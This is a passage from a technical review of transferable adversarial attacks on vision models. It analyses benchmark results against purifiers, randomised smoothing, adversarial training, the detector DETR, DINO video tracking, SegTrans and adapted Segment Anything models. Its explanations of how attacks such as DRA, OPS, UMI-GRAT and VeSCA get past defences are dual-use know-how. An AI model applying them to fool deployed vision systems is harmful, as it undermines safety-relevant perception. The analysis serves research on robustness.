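*Purification* cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. Naseer and colleagues developed self-supervised perturbation for NRP, a purifying network. NRP learns, without class labels, to turn a perturbed image into one whose features match those of the clean original. HGD, another purifier in the benchmark, learns to remove perturbations so that the classifier's later layers give the output they would for the clean image.

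DiffPure purifies images with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. The defender first adds random noise to the incoming image, then uses the model to remove the noise. The added noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation without erasing the object.

Broad perturbations should survive added noise better than fine ones. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the perturbation has a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. At a single pixel, the noise is almost five times as large as the perturbation. But if the perturbation brightens a whole patch of 15 by 15 pixels by its full budget, averaging over the patch reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.02, about a third of the brightening.

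*Randomised smoothing* replaces a single prediction with a vote. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the classifier $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

This defence guarantees that if the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, that length is about 0.64. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 has a length of about 24, so the guarantee does not cover attacks at the benchmark's budget, though the vote may still resist some of them in practice.

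### Defended victims in the benchmark

The next table gives the success rates that Wang, Ge and colleagues report against defended classifiers, again at a budget of 16 and counting all images.

| Attack | Adversarial training (%) | HGD (%) | Randomised smoothing (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
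| Momentum with smoothing | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| AGS | 45.3 | 67.1 | 34.0 | 56.7 | 38.0 |
| dSVA | 42.5 | 72.7 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| LTP | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The adversarially trained classifier probably misclassifies more than a third of the images without any attack, which would explain why I-FGSM succeeds on 39.7% of images against it but on only 7.5% against an undefended ViT. Apart from DRA and OPS, every untargeted attack in the benchmark scores between 38% and 51% against this classifier, including attacks that hardly transfer to anything else. The high success rate of I-FGSM therefore probably doesn't mean that adversarial training made the classifier easier to fool. The benchmark doesn't give the classifier's clean accuracy, so its exact error rate without an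 attack is unknown.

Under this reading, dSVA and AGS have almost no effect on the adversarially trained victim, with success rates only 3 and 6 points higher than I-FGSM's. They do slightly better against randomised smoothing, with success rates 7 to 8 points higher than I-FGSM's.

Label-free surrogates do much better against DiffPure, where both attacks beat LTP, although LTP is far stronger on undefended victims. Smoothing the perturbation also helps, as the 15 by 15 patch would suggest. It raises the momentum attack's success rate against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, but slightly lowers its average on undefended victims. CDTA also blurs its perturbations, so it might do well against diffusion-based defenses, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

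NRP stops dSVA almost completely, limiting it to 15.3%. An attack is unlikely to make a classifier more accurate, so the classifier behind NRP probably misclassifies no more than about 15% of clean images. The other attacks in the table must therefore be getting through the purifier. It is unclear why dSVA fails. NRP was designed around a feature attack and might be good at removing similar perturbations, but LTP also attacks features and still reaches 69.8%.

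DRA and OPS get past all five defences on most images. Targeted tests make it less likely that OPS merely ruins the picture. With 300 steps, OPS made the adversarially trained victim predict the attacker's chosen class on 45.2% of images, while no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%. The victim's errors on clean images are very unlikely to explain this result, because there are 1,000 possible classes.

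### Robust classifiers and purifiers at smaller budgets

Malik and colleagues also used their label-free surrogates to attack adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers. They report that classifiers trained against perturbations with a large per-pixel limit were less vulnerable but also less accurate on clean images, which is the usual trade-off in adversarial training.

Adversarial training worked well against small perturbations in tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues at a budget of 4. Seven attacks using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on at most 2.2% of the images that both had classified correctly, so sharing the victim's architecture helped little. Transfer between four different adversarially trained classifiers was somewhat higher, averaging about 6% with either PGD or OPS.

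A low transfer rate can mean that the surrogate is poor or that the victim is hard to fool even with full access. To separate the two, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the white-box rate, which is the success rate of the same attack computed on the victim itself. When PGD is computed on the robust Swin-B, the transfer rate is 2.2% to the robust ConvNeXt-B and 13.6% to the robust ViT-B. The white-box rates are 14.2% and 42.0%, so the transfer attack achieves about 15% of the white-box rate on the first victim and 32% on the second. This measure would be useful for label-free surrogates too.

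Purifiers did much worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a pipeline in which a fast diffusion purifier cleaned the image before a ResNet-50 classified it. Because the purifier was random, they averaged the gradient over five runs at each step. They then tested the attacked images on eight other purifiers, ranging from blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure and newer diffusion methods. At a budget of only 4, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average.

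However, the attacker in this test knew the classifier, because every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept it fixed to test whether purifiers share weaknesses. Attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones, so sharing the classifier wasn't enough for success, though it surely helped. The result shows that hiding the choice of purifier gives little protection once an attacker has the classifier. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker with a label-free surrogate, whose attack would have to get past the purifier and also transfer to an unknown classifier.

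## Measuring transfer to object detection and segmentation

An attack on a classifier can be measured by counting misclassified images, but a detector or segmentation model makes many predictions per image and can go wrong in several ways at once. Malik and colleagues tested their label-free autoencoders on a detector and on a method for segmenting video. Both scores fell, the detector's by up to 70%. These results do not clearly show that the attack works regardless of the task, because both victim models used features learned from ImageNet, as the classifiers did.

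### How a perturbation spoils boxes and masks

The detector was DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). A ResNet first turns the photograph into a feature map with 1/32 of its height and width. A transformer then combines information from all positions and fills 100 slots, each with either a class and a box or "no object". COCO photographs contain seven objects on average, so most slots should contain "no object".

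A perturbation computed without a task changes the feature map that every slot depends on, though it can't target a particular slot. If the features of a dog become weak, the dog's slot may output "no object". If they resemble a sheep's, the slot may keep the box but change the label. The box can also move or shrink. DETR's decoder, the part that fills the slots, attends mostly to the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs, and a perturbation can corrupt these too. Changes to the background may even produce boxes where there is no object.

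Mean average precision merges all these failures into one number. Suppose a photograph contains one dog, whose true box is 10 by 10 pixels. The detector draws a box of the right size but 2 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 pixels and together cover 120, an overlap of 0.67. This counts as correct at the thresholds 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 but not at the six higher ones, so the score is 40 out of 100. A shift of 4 pixels gives an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43, and a score of zero. The detector would also score zero if it missed the dog, or if it drew a perfect box but labelled the dog a sheep. If it drew a perfect box and labelled it correctly, but was more confident about a second "dog" on an empty patch of lawn, it would score 50.

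The Jaccard index can also give different errors the same score. Suppose a dog covers 60 pixels. A mask that misses 20 of them scores 40/60, or 0.67. A mask that covers the whole dog and 30 pixels of lawn scores 60/90, also 0.67. Malik and colleagues report only the overall scores, so their results don't show which failures the attack caused.

### The DETR and DINO results

Malik and colleagues attacked DETR and DINO using the autoencoders they had trained on COCO photographs, paintings and comics, with and without adversarial pixel restoration. They tested DETR on 5,000 COCO photographs and DINO on about 2,000 frames from DAVIS, a collection of short videos with object masks. The budget was apparently 25.5, as in the paper's main experiments. Without an attack, DETR scores 39.7 and DINO 61.8.

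| Pretext task | Training images | DETR, ordinary training | DETR, adversarial training | DINO, ordinary training | DINO, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | COCO | 19.3 | 14.6 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| Rotation | Paintings | 17.2 | 11.9 | 52.6 | 46.9 |
| Rotation | Comics | 34.3 | 13.3 | 57.8 | 47.8 |
| Jigsaw | COCO | 24.7 | 14.5 | 53.9 | 46.6 |
| Jigsaw | Paintings | 24.1 | 14.0 | 53.2 | 48.5 |
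| Jigsaw | Comics | 38.0 | 20.8 | 58.3 | 51.7 |

Adversarial training strengthened the attack in all twelve comparisons, with the largest gain for rotation on comics. The best surrogate against DETR cut its score by 70%, while the best one against DINO cut its score by only 25%.

The detector results closely follow the earlier results on ImageNet classifiers. Across the twelve surrogate autoencoders, the average accuracy of the seven convolutional classifiers has a correlation of 0.96 with DETR's score under attack and 0.86 with DINO's. The surrogates aren't independent, but an attacker could have predicted most of the DETR ranking without testing a detector. These correlations could arise because the attack damages features that all these victims share, or simply because the stronger attacks do more damage to the picture.

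### A different task, but similar features

DETR's backbone started as a ResNet pretrained to classify ImageNet with labels. In the ResNet-50 version, it holds 23.5 million of the detector's 41.3 million parameters. The backbone's learning rate during training on COCO was a tenth of the transformer's, which should have kept its features closer to the original ones, although hundreds of epochs could still change them considerably.

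Two of the seven convolutional classifiers in the earlier tests, ResNet-152 and Wide-ResNet-50, are closely related to DETR's backbone. The DETR test therefore shows that a detector is still vulnerable after its backbone gets a new task, new training images and a transformer on top. It is weak evidence that the attack would work on a detector with very different features. This limitation matters more to someone trying to explain transfer than to an attacker, who only needs the victim to have a common type of backbone.

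The surrogates trained on COCO had another possible advantage, because they learned from the same kind of photographs as the detector. Their 40,000 training photographs may also have included some of the 5,000 test photographs. Neither advantage seems to have mattered much, since after adversarial training the surrogates trained on paintings did better against DETR with both pretext tasks, by 2.7 points for rotation and 0.5 for jigsaw.

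The tables contain no random-noise control, but the weakest surrogate is a rough substitute. Perturbations from the jigsaw autoencoder trained on comics without adversarial perturbations left DETR at 38.0, less than two points below its clean score. Perturbation size alone therefore can't explain a fall to 11.9, unless this surrogate's perturbations used much less of the budget than the others. Ruling out a generic pattern would require a test that swaps perturbations between images.

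Malik and colleagues report a clean score of 39.7 for DETR, whereas the original paper reports 42.0 for the ResNet-50 version. Their score may be lower because they left out a step in the original evaluation. When a slot's top prediction was "no object", that step replaced it with the slot's second choice, which raised the score by 2 points. Including the step would have counted some objects as found that were otherwise missed, and the attack might have looked slightly weaker.

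Attacks from surrogates trained with labels can also transfer to detectors, as Naseer and colleagues had already shown by cutting RetinaNet's score by 90% with a VGG-16. They used a different detector and a more lenient metric, so comparing their result with the label-free one doesn't show which surrogate is better.

### A video test without a trained segmentation model

The victim in the video test was DINO, which is a feature extractor rather than a segmentation model. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, describes the test. The tester supplies the true mask for the first frame. DINO computes features for every patch of the next frame, and the program gives each patch the label of the patches it most resembles in the previous frame. Repeating this carries the mask through the video without any training for segmentation.

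The test therefore measures whether features stay consistent from frame to frame. Suppose patches of dog have the features $(1,0)$ and patches of lawn have $(0,1)$. If an attack swapped these features in every frame, a classifier that uses the first feature to identify dogs would get every patch wrong. The mask would not change, because dog patches would still resemble other dog patches. If the attack swapped the features only in the second frame, the mask would mislabel every patch in that frame.

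DINO's score fell much less than DETR's. This could be partly because neighbouring frames look alike, so their perturbations may also be alike and partly cancel out in the matching. DINO also starts with a correct mask, and a slow-moving object will overlap with its old position even if the matching fails. Comparing the results with a mask that never moves would show how much of the remaining score comes from DINO's features. Another possible reason is that DINO is a vision transformer, a type of network that was harder to fool in the classification tests.

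Malik and colleagues give DINO's clean Jaccard index as 61.8, but this figure is probably the average of the Jaccard index and a second score for how accurately the mask follows the object's outline. The original DINO paper reports that average as 61.8 for its small model with 16-pixel patches, and the Jaccard index alone as 60.2. The fall from 61.8 to 46.9 is therefore probably a fall in the average.

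This test gives little information about trained segmentation models, which learn to assign classes or draw masks. It is more useful for checking self-supervised features, and researchers still use it for that. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a combined score of 83.3 on DAVIS at high resolution, 6.7 points above DINOv2. Attacking these newer models in the same way would show whether features that track objects better are also harder to disturb. Including a transformer trained with labels would also help. With 8-pixel patches, the original DINO paper reports a clean score of 66.0 for such a model and 69.9 for DINO.

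### Why attacks transfer poorly between segmentation models

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes two reasons why attacks on one trained segmentation model often fail on another. The first, called tight coupling, is that models use context to recognise objects. A model may recognise a damaged motorcycle from the rider on top of it, so perturbing an object isn't enough if its surroundings still reveal what it is. The second, called feature fixation, is that models rely on different parts of the same image, and the perturbation overfits to the parts the surrogate uses.

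Their attack hides most of the picture from the surrogate. The program divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a small rectangle at a random position in each, and blackens the rest. It does this five times per step and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that increases the total loss:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $m_j$ is 1 inside the visible rectangles and 0 elsewhere, and $y$ contains the correct class of every pixel. The attack has to mislead the surrogate when only fragments of the image are visible, so it can't depend on one arrangement of objects or on a few regions. The surrogates are segmentation models trained with labels, and the loss also requires labels because it compares the surrogates' output with the correct classes.

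SegTrans was tested with a budget of 8, less than a third of that used by Malik and colleagues. With an FCN segmentation model as the surrogate, it reduced the class-averaged Jaccard index of another segmentation model, DeepLabV3+, from 75.6 to 13.0 on the PASCAL VOC photographs. PGD reduced it to 37.7. Over twelve combinations of surrogate, victim and dataset, the average drop was 51.6 points for SegTrans, 41.8 for the momentum attack and 29.8 for PGD. The best earlier method, EBAD, which combines several surrogates, averaged a drop of 43.0 points. *TranSegPGD* (2023) introduced an attack that gives pixels different weights during the optimisation, and its average drop was 32.4 points.

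Part of SegTrans's lead comes from distorting the image more. The distortion figures Song and colleagues report correspond to a typical pixel change of about 7.5 for SegTrans, 6.2 for the momentum attack and 3.3 for PGD and EBAD. All four stay within the limit of 8, but SegTrans moves nearly every pixel value almost that far. EBAD outperforms the momentum attack with about half the distortion, so distortion alone doesn't determine the result. A comparison at equal distortion would show how much the masking contributes.

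Song and colleagues included a noise control, which the DETR test lacked, and found that Gaussian noise reduced the victim's score by only 2.5 points. They also found that attacks worked better on objects with the background removed, which supports their explanation based on context. However, an object on a black background is an unusual input for these models, and that alone may make them easier to fool.

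Their results also help separate the effect of the backbone from the effect of the rest of the model. The table shows how many points DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone lost on PASCAL VOC with each surrogate.

| Surrogate model | MobileNet backbone | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 35.0 | 62.6 | 73.6 |
| PSPNet | 33.7 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| DeepLabV1 | 38.1 | 61.5 | 73.3 |
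| DeepLabV3+ | 25.0 | 58.8 | 70.5 |

The bottom right entry is the white-box case, where the surrogate is the victim itself. An FCN with the same backbone does slightly better, while DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet backbone is the worst surrogate in the table. On average, changing the backbone shifts the drop by up to 36 points, while changing the segmentation architecture shifts it by at most 7. Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate has little impact, which for this victim is roughly true of the architecture but clearly not of the backbone.

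All these models perform the same task, so the table doesn't directly measure transfer between tasks. But it suggests that transfer depends more on similar features than on similar outputs, which would explain how an autoencoder could fool DETR. Some of the ResNet-101 models may also have started from the same pretrained weights, which would make transfer between them even easier.

SegTrans's masks don't depend on labels, so an attacker could use them with a label-free surrogate and maximise the surrogate's reconstruction error or the change in its features. Song and colleagues didn't try this, and they haven't extended their attack to classifiers or detectors.

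### Attacks on Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces a mask for whatever the user indicates, for example with a click or a box. A large vision transformer encodes the image, and a small decoder turns that encoding and the user's prompt into a mask. SAM doesn't assign classes to its masks, but it was trained on example masks, so its encoder isn't a label-free surrogate. Its weights are public, and other researchers have adapted it for many specialised tasks.

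*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attacked several of these adapted models through the public encoder. The attacker doesn't know the victim's task or training images, but most of the victim's weights come from the surrogate, as in other attacks on a public backbone.

Their attack, UMI-GRAT, first computes one perturbation that disturbs SAM's features on most of 20,000 ordinary images, and uses it as the starting point for each new image. It then maximises

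$$\Big\|\Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,\Delta_i\Big\|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the features after the $i$-th of the encoder's $m$ parts and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. Without the sum, this would be an ordinary attack on the encoder's output. The noise imitates the unknown changes that fine-tuning makes to the encoder, so that the attack favours perturbations that work in spite of them.

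Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a stronger attack, VeSCA, in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. It searches for groups of four adversarial images whose weighted averages all disturb the encoder too, then picks one of these averages at random. If all four images are within the budget, every average is too. VeSCA also pulls the image's features towards the average features of 40 photographs from SAM's training set.

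The next table gives results at a budget of 10. The first row comes from Xia and colleagues and the others from Qin and colleagues.

| Victim | Measure | Clean | Momentum | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical SAM (organs in CT scans) | Dice score | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 | – |
| Shadow-SAM (shadows) | Balanced error | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| SAM-Road (roads in aerial images) | Recall | 67.9 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
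| Grounded-SAM (objects named in text) | mAP | 51.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

The Dice score is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. For a single region, a Dice score $D$ on a 0–1 scale corresponds to a Jaccard index of $D/(2-D)$, so 0.819 corresponds to 0.69 and 0.052 to about 0.03. The masks for CT scans are therefore almost useless after UMI-GRAT. Shadow-SAM remains much more accurate. Its balanced error, which averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, is 13.2, compared with 50 for random guessing, so it still classifies most pixels correctly.

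The noise in the loss accounts for most of UMI-GRAT's success on CT scans. Adding the noise to the momentum attack lowered the Dice score from 40.8 to 6.3, while adding only the universal starting point lowered it to 37.5. On photographs of camouflaged animals, neither made much difference, because the momentum attack already transferred well by itself. Xia and colleagues attribute this to how closely these photographs resemble SAM's training images.

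Qin and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 12.7%, which corresponds to 2.9 points of recall on SAM-Road. VeSCA also needs more computation than the competing methods because it optimises over a dozen candidate images for every image it attacks. Its pull towards SAM's training images matters more than the random averages. Adding this pull raised the error on Shadow-SAM from about 6 to 11.5.

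The comparison also includes Attack-SAM, which targets the complete model, including its masks, instead of the encoder's features. It was the weakest attack on all four kinds of victim that Qin and colleagues tested, and it left Grounded-SAM at 46.4. This supports the idea that attacks on features transfer better to other tasks than attacks on a model's output.

SAM-Road appears to be the victim model whose encoder was fully fine-tuned, yet even the momentum attack halved its recall. Full fine-tuning is therefore not a dependable defence, although classifiers fully fine-tuned on ImageNet kept most of their accuracy under attack in Pulfer and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used much smaller perturbations, and SAM-Road's fine-tuning may have changed its encoder less.

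Transfer to other versions of SAM also seems to depend on how similar they are to the original. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) reports that an attack computed on SAM at a budget of 8 severely degraded HQ-SAM, whose architecture is close to SAM's, while the lightweight MobileSAM was less affected. *TranSegPGD* tested a more distant pair by attacking SAM with examples computed on PSPNet, a segmentation model trained with class labels. This is closer to the situation of an attacker using a label-free autoencoder, which shares no weights with the victim.

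### From one detector to another

*Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) reports a small experiment suggesting that a shared task is not enough for attacks to transfer well between detectors. The surrogate was an R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained with labels, and the victim was a similar detector with a MobileNet backbone. On 500 COCO photographs, at a budget of 16, PGD reduced the surrogate's mAP from 33.5 to 0.02 but the victim's only from 53.7 to 45.0. The paper's own attack reduced the victim's to 43.3, a loss of 19%.

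Malik and colleagues' best autoencoder cut DETR's score by 70%, although it was never trained to detect objects. The larger budget explains some of this difference, and the attack procedure may too, since the 2025 experiment used only ten steps. The MobileNet detector's clean score is also suspiciously high compared with the larger ResNet-50 detector's, so the two scores may come from different settings. Even so, the result fits the SegTrans table, where surrogates with a MobileNet backbone transferred poorly to a victim with a ResNet backbone.

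In their 2026 review, Wang, Ge and colleagues say that transfer to detectors is closely linked to information about object boundaries, both local and across the whole image. This is plausible for DETR, whose decoder depends on the extremities of objects. The link might also favour pretext tasks such as restoring rotated pictures, because a network has to locate the edges of objects to put them back in place. A direct test would be to measure how much a perturbation moves DETR's boxes, separately from how often it changes their labels.

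Separating the effect of the task from that of the features would take a larger experiment. A researcher could build a classifier, a detector and a segmentation model on each of several backbones, including a labelled ResNet, a self-supervised ResNet and one trained from scratch on COCO. The researcher would run the same label-free attack against every model at budgets of 8 and 16, with random noise and perturbations swapped between images for comparison. If the damage depended mainly on the backbone and hardly on the task, DETR's fall to 11.9 would best be seen as another successful attack on ImageNet features.
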